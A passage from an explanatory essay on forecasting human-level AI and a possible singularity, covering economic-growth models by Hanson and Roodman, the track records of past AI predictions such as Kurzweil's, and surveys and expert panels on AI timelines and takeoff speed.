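| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If the next mode speeds up growth by one of these three ratios, the economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. In a later version of the abstract, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within the next century.

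The timing of the next growth mode is much less certain than its speed. Hunting lasted for about nine doublings of world output and farming for fewer than eight, but industry had already produced more than nine. If industry had lasted for only as many doublings as either of them, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as many as the growth of brains did, the date is 2072, and other ways of counting give 2067, 2075 and 2120. When Hanson refitted the model using only data up to 1900, the estimated date of the transition to industry moved from 2020 to about 2060, but the doubling time stayed nearly the same.

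Even the doubling time for industry now looks doubtful. Hanson's formula puts growth in 2020, the halfway point of the transition, at the average of the farming and industrial rates, or between 5% and 6% a year. According to Roodman, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is slightly less than 4% a year. The forecast of a doubling time measured in weeks comes from dividing the industrial doubling time by one of three past ratios, so its apparent precision means little.

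### Roodman's explosion in 2047

David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wanted a model that included the accidents of history, such as plagues and the fall of empires. In his technical paper, Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the economy's growth rate has a part that depends on its size, a constant part and a random part:

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shocks

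World output is y, and s, B and δ are numbers to estimate from the data. If B is zero, the economy's size doesn't affect its growth rate. Using estimates of output from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman found that B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of the economy therefore raises the size-dependent part of the growth rate by almost half.

He explains the acceleration with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Suppose it reinvests enough in a generation to double everything. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so the next generation adds 4 units to each input instead of 1. Each input grows from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6, or 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first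 generation and ninefold in the second. Standard growth models avoid this acceleration because they assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much a society invests in it.

Roodman then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one, the economy exploded before 3000 BC, and in others it still had not by AD 5000. In simulations starting from actual output in 2019, the median explosion date is 2047, and 95% of the dates fall between 2031 and 2063. In the model, the probability that no explosion ever comes is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

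That range is far too narrow to use as a forecast. It allows for random events and for errors in estimating the numbers in the equation, but it assumes that the equation is right. Roodman tested that assumption by fitting the model to the data before each date and comparing the next figure with simulated ones. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in about 90% or more of the simulations, so the model underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution. The four most recent figures, from 1990 on, were all low compared with the simulations. Without the constant and the shocks, the fitted curve implies growth of about 7% in 2020, roughly twice the rate of the preceding two decades.

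The median of 2047 is close to Kurzweil's 2045, but the methods were entirely different and the agreement is probably a coincidence. When Hanson fitted a plain hyperbola to a similar series, the curve reached infinity in 2004.

Roodman does not expect infinite output either. Inventions take time to spread, which alone would keep output finite. When he added depletable natural resources to his model, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. He takes the model's infinite output as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could shoot up or crash. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another explosion.

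### How much of the record is data

Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, so many of these studies rely on estimates from an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged jokingly that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky" for the early figures.

For most of the period these researchers studied, a curve fitted to output is largely a curve fitted to the same guesses about population. The income figures that DeLong (1998) used begin in 1820. For earlier periods, he inferred income from population growth, using a relationship observed mostly between 1850 and 1950. Roodman's first figure, for 10,000 BC, is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year.

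Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argued that the ancient figures are too unreliable to show that growth accelerated steadily before modern times. Kremer's own appendix lists world population in 4000 BC as 7 million in his main series and 86.5 million, twelve times as many, in an older series by Edward Deevey. In the main series, growth then sped up, to about 0.08% a year until AD 1. In Deevey's, it fell to only 0.01% a year, much slower than in the previous four millennia.

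Kremer ran his regression on both his main population series and Deevey's, and got nearly the same slope, 0.524 and 0.522 percentage points of growth per billion people. This is better evidence that the ancient figures hardly affect the result than that errors in the data did not matter much, as Kremer concluded. Population was so small before 1700 that the last three centuries largely determine the slope. Kremer still found a relationship when he gave more weight to long periods, which reduces this problem but cannot make the early estimates more accurate.

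In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman conceded that the data are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may offer no more insight than a verbal debate. He still defended trying to model the randomness in history properly. He wrote that if a researcher calls every deviation from a curve an error, then any curve fits, even the Manhattan skyline.

### What recent growth looks like

The best data are the most recent, and they do not point to an explosion in growth. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900 with no sign of speeding up, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. Some economists doubt that growth is even exponential. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) rises by roughly constant amounts, so its percentage growth slowly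 falls. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reached the same result with a different statistical method, even when they gave it a low prior probability. But for the distant past, Philippon's model allows the size of these increases to change occasionally, so it does not rule out another jump.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity in economic statistics. If computers were beginning to replace labour throughout the economy, productivity growth should speed up and capital's share of income should climb toward 100%. He found that productivity growth had not sped up. Capital's share had risen, but so slowly that he concluded a singularity was about a century away or more. His data predate today's AI systems, and his tests, like Christiano's doubling test, would not detect a takeoff that had not yet spread through the economy.

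Growth accelerated in the past because more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Open Philanthropy's report argues that AI could restore it, because machines able to do people's work could produce the output needed to build more machines. If so, growth could accelerate without a higher birth rate. But the acceleration would begin when such machines exist, and the growth rates of farming populations can't be used to predict when that will be. Economic history is a reason to take explosive growth seriously if AI can replace human researchers, but it is weak evidence for a date such as 2047.

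## How earlier predictions turned out

People have put dates on human-level AI since the 1950s, so some of the forecasts are old enough to check. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They could not do so by 1985. Also in 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent" machine before the end of the twentieth century. That didn't happen either, though his forecast allowed for a substantial chance that it wouldn't. Vinge's thirty-year forecast expired in 2023, but his outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

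The most famous failed prediction of the period may never have been made. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach that quoted Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. Minsky later denied saying it.

Researchers polled at about the same time were much more cautious. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence, and published the answers in 1973. Most of them did not expect it by 2014, and they were right. Typical opinion in the field was apparently much more accurate than the predictions people remember.

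### Ninety-five dates in a spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analyzed a set of predictions instead of relying on such anecdotes. For the paper, two researchers at the Singularity Institute (the earlier name of Yudkowsky's institute) searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median expert's answer if a source reported several opinions. If a predictor mentioned only superintelligence or a partial form of AI, he used that date unchanged. Michie's poll of 67 people seems to have counted as one entry, with the same weight as Darrach's article.

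The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years away, making this the most common range. A common explanation is that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make the predictor's work look relevant, but too distant to be proved wrong during the predictor's career. The data can't show whether predictors had this motive.

Armstrong and Sotala also found the same pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed, and took this as a sign that newer predictions suffer from the same errors. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed by then. A 1970 prediction that AI would come in 2050 could not appear among the failures, however bad its reasoning.

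Armstrong and Sotala tested a second explanation, the Maes-Garreau law. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed it in 2007 and named it after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. In the version they tested, experts predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death, and they concluded that the law was false. They did not calculate how many dates would fall in that window by chance, so a weak tendency could still exist.

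Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, this came from misreading a spreadsheet column, and both Armstrong and Sotala agree. The column recorded how each person had arrived at a date. The 62 supposed experts were the entries marked "expert authority", which roughly meant that the date rested on an expert's unexplained opinion. They included the journalist Darrach, while Good, Moravec and Kurzweil appeared in both groups because they gave reasons on some occasions and not on others.

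Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictors' occupations. "AGI researchers" work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like breadth.

| Group | AI expected in 10 to 25 years | AI expected in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

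So the groups do differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse. AGI researchers gave a date 10 to 25 years away twice as often as other AI researchers. They may know more about the subject, or they may have entered the field because they were already optimistic. AI Impacts considers the second effect a plausible source of bias toward early dates, and also notes that optimistic predictions may be more likely to get published. Neither the original comparison nor the corrected one measures accuracy, because none of the predictions in the data could yet have been right.

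### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil made many predictions about ordinary technology as well as about the singularity, so graders have many more to check. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up 86%, the figure his admirers usually quote.

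Armstrong distrusted this score and recruited volunteers to check it. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, a 2013 post, he divided the same book's chapter on 2009 into 172 statements. Nine people rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, though most rated only some. A separate group, recruited through the site Youtopia, where volunteers earned points, gave harsher ratings. For the book's 2019 predictions, 34 volunteers rated 105 statements, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results. In the table, "true" and "false" include the volunteers' "weakly true" and "weakly false".

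| Grader | Year predicted | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Some of the gap comes from Kurzweil's generous reading of his own predictions. He marked as correct his prediction that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry by 2009. His evidence included phones in shirt pockets, which most people would not call embedded, as well as music players worn on sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets.

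The score also depends on how late predictions are counted. Kurzweil predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. IBM had one under construction in 2010 and planned to start it up in 2012. Kurzweil defended such near misses by saying that he had made his predictions by decade, and that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries. This is a reasonable defence of his general outlook, but a score that includes near misses doesn't measure whether things happened on time. Without the "essentially correct" group, the score is 78%.

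The graders also counted predictions differently. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, and complained that the second half was trivial. Splitting the sentence this way gives Kurzweil one point out of two, though a grader who treated it as a single prediction would probably mark it false.

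Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster, since even 30% is better than chance for claims this specific, but very poor at assessing himself. However, nobody calculated what chance would be, and the predictions vary enormously in difficulty. The volunteers gave their highest accuracy rating for 2019 to the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue.

Kurzweil also had a financial interest in his score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* pointed out that his businesses depended on the credibility of his vision, including Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course. But people without such a business also grade themselves generously. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, the futurist Andy Hines reported that 66% of his own forecasts from the 1990s were correct and another 22% were essentially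 correct, for a total of 88%.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worst on virtual reality. All 34 volunteers agreed on only five statements, which were all about realistic virtual presence or touch, and they judged all five false. A reader of Armstrong's post commented in 2020 that Kurzweil had done much better on software. Speech recognition and translation apps had become good enough for ordinary conversation, though only in the previous few years. Even these better predictions ran late, since Kurzweil had expected people to dictate most of their text by 2009.

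Kurzweil's economic forecasts also failed, though less noticeably. He expected accelerating technology to speed up growth, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* found no such speedup in American output from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of a housing bubble, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil acknowledged that productivity figures were a puzzle for his thesis.

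### The bet on 2029

Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he cannot influence how that prediction is judged. In 2002 he and Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, put up $20,000 on whether it would come true. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, lists this as the first of its long-term bets. The stake plus interest will go to a foundation of the winner's choice.

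Kurzweil and Kapor negotiated demanding rules for their bet. Three judges each spend two hours interviewing the computer and two hours with each of three human competitors. The computer must fool at least two judges and rank as more human than enough of the human competitors. Ordinary Turing tests are far shorter. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. That result would not win Kurzweil the bet, but it makes his date look much more plausible than it did in 2002.

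In Kurzweil's film about the singularity, an AI character called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil granted that Kapor would win the money in that case, but argued that his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct". Four years would be a small error for a forecast made in 1999, but the bet is useful because both sides agreed beforehand that being four years late counts as losing.

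### Other futurists

To find out which methods of prediction work, the software engineer Dan Luu graded predictions by well-known futurists. He started from Wikipedia's list of futurists, so that he would not be choosing people for their successes or failures, and graded the predictions that were specific enough and old enough to judge. Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu took Kurzweil's predictions from a list on Wikipedia, which partly explains why Kurzweil's score is so far below the volunteers' figure.

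Luu blamed Kurzweil's errors on a habit of expecting exponential growth everywhere and rounding the evidence up to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and would be adding more than a year within ten years. At that point, anyone still alive could expect to live indefinitely. According to Luu, life expectancy in 2001 was actually rising by 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029.

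Luu found better records among people with deep knowledge of one field, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50%. But Luu had picked these people from memory because he thought they had predicted well, so the comparison can't show that expertise caused their success. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash claims, but a cautious forecaster can get a very high percentage without saying much about the future.

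In a separate test, Holden Karnofsky wanted to assess people who had thought about AI-like advances and were not famous for being right. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein on their nonfiction, and explained the choice in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022). One success was Asimov's 1964 claim that people would use a phone's screen to see the caller, study documents and read passages from books. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, rated the three writers' results as not great but not terrible. That is more positive than Luu's verdict on the professionals, but the two projects used different graders and different kinds of prediction, so the gap is weak evidence of who was the better forecaster.

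### Sceptics with deadlines

Sceptics' predictions are harder to grade because they seldom include a date. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes two critics among its five case studies, the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. Searle argued that a program could behave exactly as if it understood Chinese and still understand nothing. His argument has no deadline and perhaps no test, since even a machine that talked perfectly would not refute it.

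David Levy, a Scottish chess master, had the clearest win of any sceptic. In 1968 he bet McCarthy, Michie and others that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating the best program of the day. McCarthy and Michie, both leading AI researchers, had been too optimistic about a game they understood well. In 1989 the program Deep Thought beat Levy in all four games.

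Other sceptics were wrong by a wide margin. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at the board game Go. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Caplan, who had a perfect score in Luu's review, bet in January 2023 that AI would not be able to get A grades on most of his economics exams by January 2029. ChatGPT had just got a D on one of them. Two months later, Caplan gave GPT-4 an A on the same exam.

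The roboticist Rodney Brooks is unusual among sceptics because he gave dates for many events at once. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) began his yearly review of the predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that he had made on 1 January 2018, which run to 2050. He predicted that driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would not operate in a major American city before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024, although its staff can advise the cars remotely. Like Kurzweil, Brooks grades his own predictions, so his totals need the same caution.

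The sample of sceptics' predictions is too small and haphazard to show how often they were right. It is still evidence that people who doubt AI can also be badly wrong about timing, and that choosing a later date does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

### What a missed date can tell us

Until human-level AI exists, everyone who predicted it for a past date is wrong. The 15 failures that Armstrong and Sotala collected are one fact, that human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, counted 15 times. If a forecaster had said every year since 1960 that human-level AI was twenty years away, 46 of those forecasts would have failed by the end of 2025. If it then arrived in 2040, the 2020 forecast would be right, but no one could have known that from the earlier failures.

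The failures count against predictions that rest only on the forecaster's authority. Armstrong and Sotala drew on research into expert judgement, which finds that experts do well when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks. People who predict human-level AI get almost no feedback, because the event happens at most once. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by "grind", meaning money and steady work, from progress by insight. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. McCarthy refused to give a date for human-level AI for this reason. A forecaster who argues that human-level AI needs no new ideas therefore deserves more attention than one who just assumes it.

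AI Impacts judged that predictions about AI are less reliable than many other kinds but could still be fairly informative, which seems about right. It makes sense to widen the range of predicted dates and, because optimists are more likely to enter the field and get published, to move it somewhat later, though there is no good way to tell how much. Kurzweil's date for dictation was years too early, but his date for the Turing test may prove too early or too late, so adding a fixed delay to all his dates would make some of them worse.

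Whether old failures apply to a new forecast depends on how similar the situations are. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes about the future of AI are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history of technology rather than about the machines. Simon's mistake will matter a lot to someone who sees today's optimism about AI as a repeat of the 1960s, and hardly at all to someone who thinks the methods have changed fundamentally. Fisher and Severini go too far if they mean that evidence can't help, because forecasters can also make predictions that people can check along the way, as the AI 2027 scenario did. For the same reason, Kurzweil's 105 statements about 2019 are more useful than Simon's one missed deadline. They covered many technologies, and most could have come true without human-level AI.

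## What surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms say

Surveys include researchers who would never have published a date, and everyone in a given survey answers about the same event. Surveys also have selection problems, because most people invited do not reply. Recent results range from the early 2030s to the end of the century, and much of that range comes from differences in how the question is worded.

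### Polls of researchers since 2012

In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller polled people at conferences on AGI and on the philosophy of AI, members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited AI authors. The median respondent gave a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the most-cited authors, as Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. The largest group, 72 people, came from an AGI conference, and according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the AGI groups gave the earliest dates.

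Since 2016, AI Impacts has run a larger survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. In one question, it asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In another, it asks when machines will be able to perform every occupation. Both questions are about what will be feasible, so slow adoption should not affect the answers.

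| Survey | Respondents | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) combined the answers to the 2023 survey by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. The average curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

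The date for all tasks changed most between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when it moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT's release between those surveys is the obvious explanation, but different people answered each time. A separate survey in late 2019 questioned some of the 2016 respondents again. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change could be due to chance, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The researchers newly contacted for that survey held views similar to those from 2016.

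AI Impacts published its latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies (10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

### What researchers expect after human-level AI

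Some of these surveys also asked about takeoff. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines would be to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years, assuming human-level machines already existed. The median answers were 10% and 75%. The most-cited authors were more doubtful, with medians of 5% and 50%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) reports medians of 10% and 50% for a similar question that AI Impacts asked in 2016. In 2022 the thirty-year median was 60%.

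So the typical researcher considers a takeoff of under two years possible but unlikely. The answers are much less informative about slower takeoffs, because takeoffs of three years and 29 years both count as "within thirty".

AI Impacts also asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion. In its version, AI systems do nearly all research and development, which speeds up AI progress, and in less than five years this feedback makes technological progress more than ten times faster. In 2016, 12% of respondents thought it "quite likely" that the argument was broadly correct, 17% thought it likely, 21% gave it about an even chance, 24% thought it unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. In 2022 and 2023, a small majority gave it at least about an even chance. These answers are less sceptical than the 10% figure for superintelligence within two years, but they are compatible with it because five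 years is longer and research could speed up tenfold before machines surpass people at everything.

A 2016 poll with a different format produced a more dismissive result. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, two-thirds chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter chose "never". The "more than 25 years" option grouped people who expected superintelligence in 2045 with those who expected it in 2500.

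### Newer panels and platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, runs a panel that answers questions about AI every month. Its members include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its aim as mapping the full spectrum of expert and public opinion. The institute also surveys superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site but are not necessarily experts on AI.

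In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI, using a demanding definition: a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

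These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than the date by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not. A person whose beliefs matched the medians would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050, a 50% chance by about 2057 and a 60% chance by 2065.

The panel also estimated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to an effect comparable to that of electricity, 24% to one comparable to that of agriculture, and 11% to the top level, which is comparable to the rise of humans and is the only level that resembles a singularity.

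Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts anyone can submit, has a long-running question about when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, and score highly on academic and programming tests. The median answer fell from the 2050s in early 2022 to the early 2030s by the end of 2023, and has stayed near there. The forecasters choose to take part, so they may be unusually interested in AI. The question also sets a much easier target than automating every office job, because developers can work toward a short list of tests.

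The newest and smallest poll, run by the news site Cybernews from 1 to 9 October 2026, questioned 103 researchers who had published on AI or contributed to papers about it. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. It also reports that 26% thought AI could already improve itself recursively with little human help, and another 21% expected this within two years. With only 103 respondents, each of these shares could be off by eight or nine percentage points through chance alone.

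About 66% of respondents thought AGI already existed or was at most five years away, but 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least about 18% must therefore have given both answers, which fit together poorly. Either they expect the breakthrough very soon, or they did not connect the two questions. For superintelligence, the share who thought a breakthrough was necessary rose to 70%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité*.

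### Why the dates differ by decades

The gap between the forecasts for all tasks and all occupations is the clearest sign that wording affects the answers. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, and the date for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks. It was 69 years later in the 2023 survey and 56 years later in the 2024 survey. Each respondent answered only one of the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile them. The occupation version also asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon, before its main question, which may have made people think harder about difficult cases. AI Impacts says the reason for the gap is unclear.

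News reports usually give only the date for all tasks, 2047, which leaves out the answers to the other question. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines*, a reanalysis of the 2023 answers for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski pools both questions and suggests summarising the result as a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range represents the respondents' views much better than the single date.

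AI Impacts' date of 2042 is earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050, although its definition looks harder to meet on ability alone. AI Impacts requires machines to do everything, including plumbing, for less than a human worker. The institute's AGI must beat very good professionals and be on sale, and most of the panel must agree that it qualifies, but it does not have to do physical work and can cost five times as much as a person. Definitions therefore explain less of the gap than they seem to, though the need for panel agreement may add some years to the institute's date. The rest of the gap probably comes from who answered, or from people answering about human-level AI in general rather than the definition they were given.

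The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of panel members would later say that each one best matched reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress and changed the wording after critics objected. The two figures can be very different, since an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The question also had no "none of these" option, so panel members could choose the rapid scenario merely because the other two fit worse.

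Low response rates add uncertainty of unknown size. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates, which is reassuring, but such a check cannot reveal the opinions of people who did not reply. In the 2024 sample, staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, according to Portfolio, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. These researchers know the newest systems best, but they also have a financial and professional stake in them, so it isn't obvious that including more of them would make the forecast more accurate.

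The answers behind the 2042 date were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. The respondents had not seen GPT-5, released in August 2025, or any of the 2026 models. The same people might well give an earlier date if surveyed again. But the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered about 16 months after they did and gave a later year, so the age of the answers can't explain most of the disagreement.

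### Forecasts of a sudden acceleration

In most surveys, people estimate when AI will reach some level of ability. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot study of how quickly AI might improve. For METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029.

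The study measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The forecasters had to predict whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year over the two-year period.

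The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that tests had shown AI outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. Success on day-long research tasks would have changed few minds, since many of the forecasters already expected it by 2027. Evidence from longer projects could therefore settle much of this disagreement.

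In the study, experts and superforecasters estimated the probability of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a single year and disasters on the scale of COVID. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Their disagreement about the consequences remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

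With only eighteen participants, the study's percentages are weak evidence. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and answers to several questions differed by factors of a thousand or more. METR calls the results only suggestive. The study is more useful for showing that participants disagreed less about whether automated research speeds up AI than about whether faster AI progress quickly changes the physical world.

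### How panel forecasts have resolved

Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet, but the same kinds of forecasters have usually underestimated AI's benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

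The newer panel made a similar mistake about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one set of problems soon after the survey closed, and describes this as another case of experts underestimating progress. Forecasts varied widely around the median, though, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the hard problems by 2030.

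Forecasts of METR's time horizon were better in the short run. The time horizon is the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. In May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to the forecasts for December. The experts did not expect a horizon of eight hours until 2030. If the horizon doubled only once a year from the Mythos figure, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

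Accurate benchmark forecasts do not seem to go with early dates for AGI, so these errors give little reason to move the panel's AGI date earlier. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025 about equally well, with a slight and statistically insignificant advantage for those with later dates. People who agree on next year's scores can still disagree by decades about AGI because they disagree about how much high scores matter outside the test.

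## The argument for a runaway intelligence explosion, and its critics

When AI Impacts asked researchers whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, their answers ranged from "quite likely" to "quite unlikely", and no answer was clearly the most common. The argument concerns what happens after AI reaches human level and doesn't predict when it will reach that level. People who disagree about a hard takeoff usually disagree about one of the argument's steps.

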